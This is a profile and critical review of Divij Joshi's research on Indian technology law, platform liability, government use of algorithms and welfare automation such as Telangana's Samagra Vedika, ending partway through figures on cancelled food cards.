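# Divij Joshi: career and research on automated government and AI policy in India

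## Legal education and early work in Indian technology law

Divij Joshi is an Indian lawyer and researcher who studies how governments use data and algorithms. He is a Research Fellow in Digital Societies at ODI Global, a think tank in London, and completed a doctorate at University College London (UCL) in 2026, according to his speaker profile at POINT, a conference on technology and politics.

Much of his work concerns automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Some apply rules that a programmer wrote, such as refusing an application when the recorded income exceeds a set figure. Others use machine learning to find a pattern in past cases and score new ones against it. Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build, buy or use such a system to explain and justify it, and to face consequences for its effects.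 A person whose application fails needs to know which office decided, on what grounds, and where to contest the result.

In India, many of these questions involve Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. It gives each enrolled resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, so that an agency can check that the person presenting a number is its holder. A successful check proves identity but not entitlement. Once several departments record the same number, officials can combine their data on a person, and software can then process the combined record.

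### Career to 2026

Joshi was publishing on technology law by 2014, before he graduated. According to his author profile at Bot Populi, an online magazine, he earned a B.A., LL.B. (Hons.) from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore in 2016, joined a litigation practice in Bombay, and then became a research fellow working on technology, urban governance and environmental law. Takshashila, a policy school in Bangalore, lists a research fellowship at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank, and dates his Mozilla Tech Policy Fellowship to 2019-20. As a Mozilla fellow he created the AI Observatory, a project on AI in India. He was a doctoral student at UCL by 2022.

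Some profiles of Joshi, including those from Takshashila and the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, are out of date and still describe him as a doctoral student. He was one in February 2023, when the Centre for Society and Policy at the Indian Institute of Science announced his talk on the law and political economy of information regulation. None of these profiles gives dates for his Bombay practice or his time at Vidhi.

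They also differ on his work for the Archives at NCBS, a history of science collection at the National Centre for Biological Sciences in Bangalore. CSaP lists him as a Fellow there but gives no date. The credits of the resulting guidebook, Yameen and Joshi's *Archives, Ethics and the Law in India* (2022), list him as a UCL doctoral student and the legal consultant who drafted the analysis of archival law. The archive tried an early version of the project in 2019-20, but the credits link Joshi only to the later one, so 2022 is the best date for his part. In SpicyIP's *Book Release* (2023), which announced the book, he pointed archivists to a gap in copyright law, whose only clear exception for archival purposes covers certain broadcasts of "exceptional documentary character".

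### First publications and the move to Vidhi

Joshi's earliest pieces, which were about the state, include seven from 2014 listed by the Centre for Internet and Society, a research non-profit in Bangalore. The first, a post from March, covered new official procedures for intercepting communications. That year he also compared Indian and American law on search and seizure, reviewed the tribunal and officers who hear disputes under the Information Technology Act, and wrote about the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. In early 2015 he wrote two pieces examining the surveillance industry through the trade shows where it sells its products in India.

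After Bombay he joined the Karnataka office of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, where his Observer Research Foundation (ORF) contributor profile placed him. Vidhi set up the office to work with state and local governments, and its research there has covered urban governance, sanitation and waste, and land and property rights, so city administration was part of his job before he wrote about city data. Most of his publications in 2018 and 2019, however, were about online platforms.

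### Intermediary liability

Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of online platforms for what their users post or sell. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 defines an intermediary broadly, as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for another person, or provides a service related to that record. Internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cybercafes all qualify. Social media companies do too, although Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan note in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* that the Act does not specifically mention them.

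Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries a "safe harbour". A platform is not liable for a user's unlawful material if it did not initiate, select or modify the communication, observed due diligence, and did not conspire in, abet, aid or induce the unlawful act. The Supreme Court strengthened this protection in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* by holding that a platform has to take material down only when a court or the government orders it to. Without that rule, a private company would have to judge whether the material in each complaint was lawful, and removing it would usually be the safer choice.

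Joshi wrote a report for the Centre for Internet and Society, published in May 2018, on how far Indian law complied with the Manila Principles, a set of safeguards for platforms and users that civil society groups drew up in 2015. In November, ORF published his essay "Beyond Intermediary Liability: Platform Responsibility for Harmful Speech in India". In December, Google told SpicyIP, a blog on Indian intellectual property law that Joshi wrote for, that it had removed one of the blog's pages from its search index after a complaint by the music company Saregama.

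The day before that essay appeared, the Delhi High Court decided *Christian Louboutin v Nakul Bajaj*, which Joshi analysed in two posts. The first, SpicyIP's *Delhi High Court Examines Intermediary Liability for Trademark Infringement (Part – I)* (2018), set out the facts. Louboutin, a luxury shoe brand with a trademark in its red soles, sued the website Darveys.com, alleging that it sold counterfeits and used the brand's marks on its pages and in meta-tags, the hidden keywords that search engines read. Darveys replied that the goods were genuine and that it was only an intermediary.

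The court listed tasks that an online marketplace might perform, from identifying sellers to packaging goods and offering discounts. A business that performs many of them becomes an "active participant" and loses the safe harbour. Joshi counted 21 tasks. WILMap, Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, gives the number as 26 and also describes the judgment as raising the threshold for protection. Darveys had guaranteed authenticity, commissioned checks on its supplies and arranged transport, and the court held that it was more than an intermediary. The court ordered the site to disclose its suppliers and to stop listing Louboutin products without the brand's agreement. If notified of a suspected counterfeit, Darveys would have to ask the seller for evidence, assess it, and remove the listing if the evidence was insufficient.

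In SpicyIP's *Delhi High Court Examines Intermediary Liability for Trademark Infringement (Part – II)* (2018), Joshi objected that the court had confused two legal categories. Firms that qualify for the safe harbour are a subset of intermediaries, so a firm can lose its protection and remain an intermediary with other duties under the Act. He also argued that because the Act covers only electronic records, the court should have judged physical acts, such as packing and delivering shoes, under ordinary trademark law and kept the safe harbour analysis for what happened online.

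He then asked what Darveys was liable for. Nobody had bought any of the disputed goods, and neither side had proved whether they were genuine. If they were genuine, the case depended on exhaustion, the principle that limits a trademark owner's control over resale once the goods have been lawfully sold. The court did not discuss exhaustion and reasoned instead that using the mark on counterfeit goods would amount to "aiding" an unlawful act. Joshi pointed out that aiding implies some knowledge of the act, and that the court did not explain how much knowledge is enough.

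Joshi's last objection was to the removal procedure, which requires a platform to decide for itself whether a listing is lawful and exposes it to liability if it decides wrongly. *Shreya Singhal* had freed platforms from that position. The court said the precedent did not apply to intellectual property, but Joshi thought it had not sufficiently justified this.

The outcome is easier to defend than the reasoning. Darveys advertised its goods as authentic, so a duty to check them added little to what it had already promised. The court also worried that Louboutin would have no remedy, since the sellers were abroad. Joshi accepted that counterfeits were a widespread problem and that Darveys might have struggled to escape liability if the goods had proved fake. His objection is strongest for other marketplaces. The case showed that they could lose their protection from liability by providing a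 long list of ordinary services, but didn't establish how many or which. The tension he identified has since grown. Amendments to the rules in 2026 require labelling of some content and faster removal of certain unlawful material. According to asialaw, they are a move towards proactive policing by platforms, which is in tension with *Shreya Singhal*.

### The "dynamic" blocking order

In April 2019 the same court considered film piracy in *UTV v 1337x.to*. UTV and other film companies had sued thirty websites, none of which appeared in court to defend itself. Joshi's account for SpicyIP, *Delhi High Court Issues India's First 'Dynamic' Website Blocking Injunction* (2019), focuses on a new remedy for the familiar problem of blocked sites soon reappearing at slightly different addresses.

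Under an ordinary injunction, the copyright owner would have to go back to a judge for each new address. Under a dynamic injunction, a judge first finds that a website is "rogue", meaning that it primarily or predominantly shares infringing content, and orders internet providers to block the whole site. When a copy of the site appears at a new address, the owner applies to add that address to the existing case, with a supporting affidavit. The court's Joint Registrar, an official who deals mostly with procedural matters, then decides whether the order extends to it. Anyone aggrieved can appeal. The Delhi judge borrowed the idea from Singapore, where it rested on specific legislation, but relied on the court's inherent powers instead.

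Joshi considered the judgment more carefully reasoned than earlier blocking orders, but found two large gaps in it. The judge did not decide whether the websites themselves could claim the safe harbour, which Joshi considered central to the case. The judge also held that blocking must be necessary and proportionate, and must take account of any legitimate content that would also be blocked, but he did not apply that test to each site. He classed the sites as rogue and assumed that blocking them entirely was therefore proportionate.

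Indian courts were divided on this point. The Bombay High Court had refused to block entire websites without proof of specific infringements. The Delhi court answered that listing every infringing file would overburden copyright owners when a site can change its addresses at will. That is a serious practical argument for dealing quickly with exact copies, but a weaker one for skipping the check on the original site, since every later extension depends on that first finding.

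By August, Joshi had become more critical. In SpicyIP's *Delhi HC Issues Dozens of Blocking Injunctions under the New 'Dynamic Injunction' Process* (2019), he reported that the court had issued a dozen interim orders blocking websites within about two weeks, all in suits by Warner Bros. and without hearing the other side. The orders also told two government departments to suspend the sites' domain names. Joshi could find no clear legal basis for this, and several of the names were not even registered in India. He argued that the courts had bypassed Parliament's notice-and-takedown procedure in the Copyright Act with orders "granted for the asking". He urged lawmakers and courts to consider having a neutral person verify blocking requests, much like the ombudsman that SpicyIP's founder, Shamnad Basheer, had proposed.

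The procedure has become routine. On 23 December 2025 a Joint Registrar of the Delhi High Court dealt with a request, based on the *UTV* judgment, to add 49 addresses to one case as variations of eleven sites already under injunction. Days later Ojha (2026), in *Delhi HC Grants 'Dynamic+ Injunction' to Warner Bros. and Other Studios*, reported a further order against 47 websites, again made without hearing the other side. It is harder to tell how often such orders block lawful material, and Joshi's posts give no count of wrongly blocked sites.

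### From platforms to city data

In autumn 2018, Joshi also wrote for SpicyIP about plans to use AI and blockchain, a form of shared digital ledger, in India's patent and trademark administration. His fullest early treatment of government data is *Smart Cities in India*, a Bot Populi article written with Aditya Singh Chawla, a researcher on data protection and platform regulation. The magazine dates it 19 November without a year. It probably appeared in 2020, during Joshi's Mozilla fellowship or close to its end, since he and Chawla refer to events of that year and his author profile there describes him as a Mozilla fellow.

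Chawla and Joshi begin with Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company, planned from 2017 to build a district full of sensors. Residents and activists fought the plan over surveillance and secrecy, and it collapsed in 2020. Chawla and Joshi saw India heading the same way under its Smart Cities Mission, which they describe as a 100-billion-dollar programme of urban renewal. One part of the mission, the National Urban Innovation Stack, would connect existing government databases with new data from sensors. Another, the Urban Data Exchange, would create a marketplace where private firms could use city data to build services such as identity checks, billing and complaint handling. Model policies for cities treated data as the property of particular departments, whose officials would decide what to release and to whom.

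Control therefore went to either the executive or the market, and neither arrangement gave a say to the residents the data described. Chawla and Joshi did not think privacy law or open data could fix this. Their best example is the mapping of informal settlements. A public map of a slum can reveal nothing private about any one person and still help powerful interests evict everyone who lives there. The harm falls on the group, and each resident's right over their own personal details does little to prevent it.

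Their remedy was a "data commons", in which a community manages data as a shared resource under rules it helps to write, with monitoring, proportionate sanctions and an accessible way to settle disputes. They cited attempts in Barcelona and Amsterdam, and the control that some indigenous groups have over statistics about themselves. Their account of the problem is stronger than their proposed remedy. Chawla and Joshi report no results from either European city, and they leave open who would represent a settlement whose landlords and tenants want different things from the same map. They also attribute Toronto's failure to a lack of public participation without considering other causes, such as money.

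In the article, Joshi returned to the subject of his student posts, what the state knows about its residents. In 2014 he had written about interception and searches, in which officials look for information on particular people. But the city systems collected data on everyone and fed it into decisions about roads, water, electricity and policing, often through software that a contractor ran.

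## The Mozilla Fellowship, the AI Observatory and the 2021 study of accountability policies

As a Mozilla fellow, Joshi extended his criticism of city data systems to Indian government as a whole. He argued that public bodies were using algorithms to make consequential decisions without laws to govern the practice, and that the law should require transparency and accountability. He presented the Indian evidence in the AI Observatory, then led the research for a study of the accountability policies other governments had adopted for such systems.

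Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started its technology policy fellowship in 2017 to support professionals working for a healthier internet. For 2019-20, it advertised a ten-month term, from October 2019 to July 2020, during which fellows could run campaigns, build products or try to influence policy. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that was to host another fellow, said that year's goal was "better machine decision making". Joshi still used the title of fellow in December 2020, so he either served longer than the standard term or finished his project after it.

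### The AI Observatory

Joshi launched the Observatory on 18 December 2020. The announcements omit the year, but Joshi gave the day as a Friday in *Invitation*, which fits 2020, and the project covers Aarogya Setu, the Indian government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The launch programme, the Centre for Internet and Society's *‘Automated Republic’*, paired a discussion of the Observatory with a panel of lawyers and campaigners from India and Europe on how to investigate and resist harmful systems.

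In a statement to the Mozilla Foundation, Joshi wrote that these systems were developing in a "regulatory vacuum". The phrase is too strong if it means that no law applied. In *Automated Administration*, he later pointed to India's long history of administrative law, the rules courts use to judge whether officials have used their powers lawfully, reasonably and fairly. His narrower point, that lawmakers and courts had given little thought to how those rules should apply to software, is more convincing.

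The Observatory had three parts. The first was a database of more than 70 systems that public agencies were using, including predictive policing in Delhi, smart city systems in Bengaluru and welfare algorithms in Telangana. The second analysed harms under headings such as surveillance and profiling, dispossession, and discrimination. It included case studies of police using facial recognition without legal authority, Telangana's Samagra Vedika system for checking welfare eligibility, and Aarogya Setu's opaque decisions about who could travel. The third proposed transparency and accountability as legal tools that would let citizens and independent watchdogs find out whether a system was going wrong and hold the agency or company behind it to account.

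Mozilla's announcement does not explain how Joshi found the systems, what he counted as a single system or what each entry records, so the figure of 70 is best read as a minimum. It shows that automation had spread across several areas of government by 2020, but not what share of Indian systems caused harm, and the case studies were deliberately chosen as examples of harm. Neither Joshi nor Mozilla announced a plan to keep the database up to date, so it is safest to treat it as a record of 2020.

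### Other Indian trackers

Before the Observatory, Basu and Hickok had mapped AI in Indian policing, education, defence, agriculture and public services in a working draft for the Centre for Internet and Society. They covered a range of AI technologies, including robot soldiers and software for categorising documents. Joshi focused on automated decisions, so the Observatory listed welfare checks alongside policing.

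The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, began Project Panoptic in 2020 to track facial recognition alone, a much narrower subject than Joshi's. By 2024 it had recorded more than 120 government contracts, according to Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). That number can't be compared with Joshi's 70, since an agency may sign several contracts for one system. But contracts are useful to count because each one identifies a buyer and a supplier, and anyone can check it.

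AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems and the COVID-19 pandemic in India* was a running news log that continued until at least September 2021. One item reported that Aarogya Setu had traced about 8.4 million suspected contacts in 322 days, a figure obtained through a right-to-information request. The figure indicates the app's scale, but not how many people the app flagged wrongly. More recently, researchers at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government have described in more detail how AI is used in Indian policing and justice. Delhi Police, for example, use software to sharpen poor CCTV images and match them against driving licences, voter rolls and vehicle records.

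Joshi's database was limited to public agencies. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) also covers private employers. It examines Samagra Vedika and a Haryana family database that recorded living people as dead, along with the software that Uber, Urban Company and Swiggy use to manage their workers.

For facial recognition or policing, these specialised sources are now more useful than the Observatory. The Observatory's advantage was its breadth, which is also the hardest thing for one researcher to maintain. Outsiders have to do this work because Indian agencies have no general duty to disclose the systems they use. Global Voices reported that, as of April 2026, India's AI governance framework still required neither transparency nor an assessment of a system's impact before its use.

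### The 2021 study

By then other governments had begun to impose such obligations on themselves, and Joshi's next project examined how they were working. He was lead researcher for *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), a study by two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, and the Open Government Partnership, through which governments and civil society groups agree commitments on openness. Jenny Brennan, Amba Kak and Tonu Basu led the project, so its conclusions are not Joshi's alone. In the Open Government Partnership's announcement, *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector*, the partners called it the first global study of this initial wave of policies.

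The researchers built a database of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. They interviewed decision-makers and members of civil society in the UK, the Netherlands, France, New Zealand, Canada and Chile, and in the cities of Amsterdam and New York. They also reviewed existing research and took comments from a workshop of governments carrying out commitments on algorithms and from a private roundtable at RightsCon, a digital rights conference.

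The 2021 study's definition of accountability depends on a forum, meaning a body that can enforce standards on those who build, buy or use an algorithm. Many of the policies it covers meet only part of this demanding definition. The study sorts the policies into eight types.

| Type of policy | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | Give agencies non-binding standards for judging their own practice | UK Data Ethics Framework |
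| Prohibitions and moratoria | Ban or pause uses that carry high risk | Morocco's moratorium on facial recognition |
| Public transparency | Tell people that a system exists and how it works, through registers, source code or explanations | Algorithm registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki |
| Impact assessments | Identify and reduce harm, usually before a system goes into use | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
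| Audits and inspections | Produce an independent account of how a system performs | Work by the Netherlands Court of Audit |
| Oversight bodies | Monitor agencies and advise, decide or impose sanctions | West Midlands Police ethics committee, which is advisory |
| Rights to a hearing and appeal | Give people notice of a decision and a way to contest it | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
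| Procurement conditions | Bind private suppliers by contract to standards such as transparency | Amsterdam's standard clauses |

A government can adopt several of these policies and still give the person affected no way to challenge a decision. Only rights to a hearing and appeal apply to that person's own case. The other policies work through officials, auditors, journalists or suppliers, and may prevent a bad decision without offering a way to reverse one.

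### What the researchers learned

Most governments had avoided legislation and relied on voluntary measures or executive orders, which are quicker to adopt but carry no legal penalty if an agency ignores them. In New Zealand, civil society groups were asking for the country's voluntary Algorithm Charter to become law. The researchers concluded that binding law and clear incentives inside agencies support consistent enforcement, and that press coverage and campaigning help. They added that public servants cannot pass a law on their own, and that voluntary rules might help prepare for one.

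Vague definitions hindered even willing officials. Policies referred variously to "algorithms", "automated decision systems" and "data science", so agencies were unsure whether a rule covered their software. The researchers preferred a broad definition based on use, covering any system that automates, aids or replaces a human decision. They were wary of sorting systems rigidly into high and low risk, because a seemingly minor tool can do damage in an unsupervised office. They also criticised rules that cover only "solely automated" decisions, as some in the GDPR do. Such a rule might not apply when an official approves whatever the software recommends.

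On transparency, they argued that agencies should decide who the information is for. Source code may help a specialist, but a benefit claimant needs an explanation in plain language. Agencies often object that disclosure would help people cheat. The researchers accepted that this is sometimes true, particularly of fraud detection, but warned against unsupported claims. During debate on a New York City law about police surveillance, experts testified that the required disclosures were far too general to help anyone evade the police.

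Few policies gave the public a formal part in their design or operation, and agencies that did consult mostly consulted specific groups, including the officials who would carry out the policy. It was also hard to tell who was responsible when several agencies and contractors each ran part of a system. If a city buys components separately, its conditions may not apply to some of them. The researchers recommended resources for public participation and coordination between agencies, but they had less evidence for these recommendations than for the problems they described.

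### Impact assessments

The study's most useful finding for Joshi's argument is that most algorithmic impact assessments had not substantially involved the people affected. Early proponents wanted those people to help define the possible harms and benefits, and so to influence whether an agency used a system at all. Agencies instead used the assessments mainly to assess themselves, and often did not publish the results.

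Under Canada's Directive, an agency answers a questionnaire about its system, on matters such as law, data and technology, and its answers help determine how much scrutiny the system receives. An official who underestimates a risk in good faith may therefore also reduce the safeguards against it. Publishing the answers would let outsiders challenge them, and the researchers credited Canada with moving towards publication.

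The Directive continued to serve as a model. In *How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users* (2022), Anderson, Chun and colleagues noted that others had called it a "light" approach, but they saw promise in its peer review and in requirements that grow stricter as risk increases. They recommended that regulators develop a framework combining algorithmic and human rights impact assessments with audits.

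The study had found guidance rather than obligation in Britain, but a later private member's bill would go further. The text published by the UK Parliament would require public authorities to complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL] Debate*, the official opposition's speaker in the House of Lords warned that the requirements could discourage experiment in the public sector and create a great deal of bureaucracy. The speaker preferred a duty to have regard to five general principles, including fairness and contestability. The worry is reasonable for minor tools but less persuasive for decisions on welfare or policing, since a duty to "have regard" again leaves the agency as the first judge of its own conduct.

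### Whether disclosure is enough in India

The study offers limited guidance for India. Its researchers acknowledged that it concentrated on North America and Europe, where governments had adopted more policies, and lacked critical perspectives from the Global South. The one Indian policy in their summary is Tamil Nadu's, which sets conditions for buying AI. They also stressed that evidence of effectiveness was scarce everywhere because most policies dated from 2019 or later. They interviewed people who make, implement or follow policy. Such interviews can help explain why a rule stalls inside a ministry, but they are a poor way to learn whether claimants got wrong decisions reversed.

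Recent experience in India suggests that knowing about an automated system does not always help the people it harms. In July 2025 the government introduced face scans for a programme that feeds about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. Recipients knew about the scan because they had to pass it to collect their food. Global Voices reported that by the end of the year almost half of the intended recipients had not received food because the software could not match their faces to old identity photographs. The report does not separate failed scans from other causes of missed deliveries, so the share may be too high. An entry in a public register would have told these women little they did not already know. They needed another way to prove their identity and someone with the power to release the food.

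Disclosure helps people establish what went wrong. Amnesty International (2024) tried to audit the record-matching software behind Samagra Vedika but had to stop because it could not get access. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* recommends requesting contracts, manuals and evaluation reports, which can reveal a good deal even when source code is unavailable. But Global Voices reports that the foundation that runs DigiYatra, a facial recognition service at Indian airports, is outside the Right to Information Act because private companies own about 75% of it.

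This is consistent with Joshi's position, since he asked for accountability as well as transparency, but it shows that accountability is harder to provide. A published error rate can support a court case, but someone still has to bring the case, and a family without food cannot wait for a judgment. The Observatory's proposals would have been stronger with a procedure for urgent cases, such as continuing a benefit until an official has heard the objection.

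### Official and other uses of his work

According to Joshi's profile at POINT, the House of Lords and the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression have cited his research. The commission's 2022 report, by Anderson and colleagues, lists him as a witness on 18 November 2021 and acknowledges his written memo. The Public Policy Forum's *How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users* lists five sets of memos, the last on how regulators and the public can determine the risks of algorithmic decision-making. The commission called for impact assessments and audits, which is close to the subject of the 2021 study, but Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute testified on the same day, and it is not possible to say how much of the recommendation came from Joshi.

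The claim about the Lords comes from the profile, which does not identify the document. A Lords committee called for a mandatory register of algorithms in the justice system, but UKAuthority's report on this, *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system*, does not mention Joshi. The study also appears in a catalogue of AI tools, the OECD's *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector*. The catalogue carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse its entries, and it lists no examples of anyone using the study.

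The effect of his Indian research is easier to trace. Journalists writing for the Pulitzer Center based the hypothesis of an investigation into welfare algorithms partly on his earlier work. They reported that representatives of excluded families planned to use the resulting stories as evidence in court, and that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, had noted the stories internally.

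## Research at UCL on administrative law and welfare algorithms

Joshi did his doctoral research at UCL's Faculty of Laws. According to his profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, his supervisor was Michael Veale, whose work on machine learning in public management he cites. After cataloguing automated systems for the AI Observatory, Joshi addressed whether Indian officials were using such systems lawfully in "Automated Administration", a chapter of *The Philosophy and Law of Information Regulation in India* (2022). In 2024 he helped publish an investigation of how welfare algorithms had affected people in Telangana and Haryana.

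### Why privacy law is not enough

Indian lawyers and judges, prompted largely by Aadhaar, had treated government databases mainly as a privacy problem. Joshi agrees that privacy law should help regulate automated decisions but does not think it is enough. An agency can hold accurate data lawfully and still treat someone unfairly, for instance by refusing to hear them or relying on a fact irrelevant to their case.

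Administrative law already covers faults of this kind. In *Tata Cellular v Union of India*, the Supreme Court recognised three broad grounds for challenging an official decision: the official exceeded their legal powers, used them irrationally, or followed an unfair procedure. Joshi concludes that much of the automation he examined fails tests that Indian courts have applied to human officials for decades.

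Joshi draws on similar arguments by American and British scholars. Danielle Citron, for example, points out that American agencies normally consult the public when they make a general rule, and give a person notice and a hearing when they apply one. Software can create a rule and apply it in one step, leaving people with neither protection. Joshi's contribution was to examine the Indian case law, using three systems that Indian agencies had introduced.

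### Tax, voter rolls and health insurance

The government introduced "faceless" tax assessment in 2019, and Parliament wrote it into the Income Tax Act the following year. One algorithm selects returns for scrutiny and allocates them to regional centres. Another examines the resulting draft order, "with a view to reduce the scope of discretion". The Act allows both to use AI and machine learning, but neither the Act nor the tax authority's rules specify what the algorithms should take into account.

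Joshi uses the scheme to illustrate vague delegation. He cites *Shreya Singhal* for the principle that Parliament may not give officials a power so undefined that they can exercise it arbitrarily. The law was meant to reduce officials' discretion over taxpayers, but it gives them very wide discretion over software. He says only that the provision "may" fail the test. A court could reasonably disagree, since the Income Tax Act itself defines what is taxable and assigning files at random requires little guidance. His objection is stronger for the selection of returns, because a machine-learning system could base that choice on almost any fact about a taxpayer.

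The second case began in 2015, when the Election Commission started linking voter rolls to Aadhaar. If software matched one Aadhaar record to several voter records, the Commission treated the extra ones as duplicates to remove. According to press reports, 3 million people were removed in Telangana. A petition to the state's High Court put the figure at almost 2.7 million, with another 1.9 million in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh.

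An official who holds a discretionary power must consider the merits of each case and may not pass the decision to someone else without legal authority. Joshi argues that officials can surrender their discretion, and so break this rule, if they simply approve what the software produces, even when they formally make the final decision. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. He infers that this happened from the number of deletions and the time available, which he thinks left no room for meaningful judgement. The inference is plausible, but he doesn't show the calculation, which would require the number of officials and the days they worked.

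In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a proprietary risk score in sentencing, partly because the score was only one consideration. Joshi, who describes it as a bail case, objects that the court did not clearly explain how considering software's output differs from relying on it.

His third example is software that detects fraud in Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana, a public health insurance scheme for poor households. It analyses documents, images and clinical notes. A suspicious result can lead to an investigation, the rejection of a claim and disciplinary action. Under Indian law, officials must consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. Joshi imagines software that uses a patient's social media activity or shopping, or that learns to associate a disability with fraud. A decision based on these could well be unlawful. But he had no evidence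 that the software did any of this, because the government had not disclosed the software's data or method.

Natural justice requires a decision-maker to be unbiased and to hear the person affected. A challenger needs to show only a reasonable likelihood of bias, but the courts have generally applied the rule against bias to officials with a personal or financial interest. Joshi suggests extending it to software that has learned prejudices about caste, class or gender from past decisions. He admits that such bias would be hard to prove for someone who cannot examine the system.

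The argument is strongest on the right to a hearing, because people know whether they received one. They should get notice, see the evidence against them and have a chance to answer it. Taxpayers had already complained to several High Courts that assessors finalised their bills without a hearing, and the voter petition also alleged a lack of due process. The right to reasons is narrower, because Indian law imposes no general duty to give them. Where the duty exists, an official cannot fulfil it without knowing how the software reached its result.

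Joshi wanted the higher courts to enforce these principles, since judges rather than Parliament had developed most of Indian administrative law.

### Courts and Parliament since 2022

The Bombay High Court has since done so in a faceless tax case, though not over the scheme's own algorithms. An assessing officer had demanded 279.1 million rupees from the company KMG Wires and cited three judicial decisions that did not exist. Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* attributes the citations to AI. The officer had also overlooked a supplier's detailed reply, according to the headnote of *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*. The court found a breach of natural justice, quashed the assessment and sent the case back. It did not need to examine any code, because the faults were visible in the order and the file.

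Deduplication came before the courts again during a national revision of the voter rolls that began in 2025. By then the Election Commission had newer software that compared personal details and photographs. Its manual required officials to check each suspected duplicate on the ground and offer a hearing. In November 2025 the Commission told the Supreme Court that "the strength and accuracy of the results were variable" and that it had last used the software in 2023. The Reporters’ Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, found that the Commission switched the software back on eight days later without written instructions for resolving the cases it flagged. A district magistrate told the reporters that local officers would check entries and notify voters "as they see fit". Joshi had worried about officials deferring to software, but these officers had wide discretion and no written standard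 for using it.

The Commission also introduced software to find "logical discrepancies" in the family links that voters claimed to people on rolls from 2002 to 2004. The software flagged, for example, differences in the spelling of a name and any parent less than 18 or more than 45 years older than the voter. In West Bengal it flagged about 13.6 million people according to SCC Online, or 12.5 million according to News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026). On 19 January 2026, while the revision was still going on, the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the names of the people flagged and let them submit documents or objections. Joshi had looked for these protections in administrative law.

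News On AIR reported in *Supreme Court upholds legality of ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of electoral rolls* (2026) that the Court upheld the revision as a whole on 27 May. The ruling is a substantial victory for the Commission, but it does not endorse deduplication software, which the Commission had not used in Bihar, the state where the case arose. Chief Justice Kant noted in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026) that the Bihar order required officials to give voters whose eligibility was in doubt notice, a chance to respond and a reasoned decision, with two levels of appeal.

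Parliament's main response was the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Under the Act, an organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision affecting someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. But the Act gives people no general right to have a human official review an automated decision, a right the GDPR provides in some cases. It also allows the state to use certain official databases without fresh consent when administering benefits. Most of the questions in Joshi's chapter therefore remain matters of administrative law.

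### Bismillah Bee and the wrong car

Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Joshi co-wrote two articles on welfare algorithms, published in January 2024. Tapasya, a journalist at The Reporters' Collective, did the field reporting in Telangana and Haryana. The wider project took about two years. Sambhav, writing under his full surname in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* (Shrivastava, 2024), says the team filed more than 50 right-to-information requests. The team found its most important totals in papers submitted to the courts and a state assembly.

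The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) concerns Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into profiles of residents. The AI Observatory had already covered the system. Posidex Technologies, a private company, built it for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state tried it that year for food security cards, which entitle poor families to subsidised grain, and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018. Officials had to check the system's result before deciding on an application, and could depart from it only if they gave reasons and evidence.

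The system depends on entity resolution, the matching of records in different databases that seem to describe the same person. Departments spell names and write addresses differently, so a search for identical entries would miss many true matches. According to Amnesty International's 2024 study of the software, the usual method starts by cleaning the data and discarding pairs of records that clearly do not match. The program then scores the remaining pairs for similarity and groups the records that appear to belong to one person. Its designers must set the score above which two records count as a match. Lowering this threshold finds more true matches but also joins more records that belong to different people.

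Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, lost her food subsidy through such a match. Families with a four-wheeled vehicle cannot hold a food security card, a clear rule that needed no AI to apply. The state misapplied it because the system linked her late husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car that belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

Officials cancelled Bee's card in 2016, took four years over her application to renew it, and rejected the application in 2021 because of the car. The mismatch explains that rejection but may not explain the original cancellation. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake, but refused the card again because they said the family earned too much, which the reporters found to be untrue. She was entitled to up to 12 kilograms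 of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40 rupees.

This is stronger evidence that officials gave up their discretion than anything in Joshi's chapter. They could have overruled the system, and a visit to the three rooms where Bee lived with 12 relatives might have raised doubts about the car, but Bee says nobody visited.

### How many families lost food wrongly?

Wrongful exclusion means denying someone a benefit they are entitled to, or taking it away. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. In April 2022, in a case brought by the activist SQ Masood, the Supreme Court said the state should have been more cautious and ordered it to carry out field checks on about 1.9 million cancelled cards.

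The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 (7.5% of those processed), leaving 286,165 pending.

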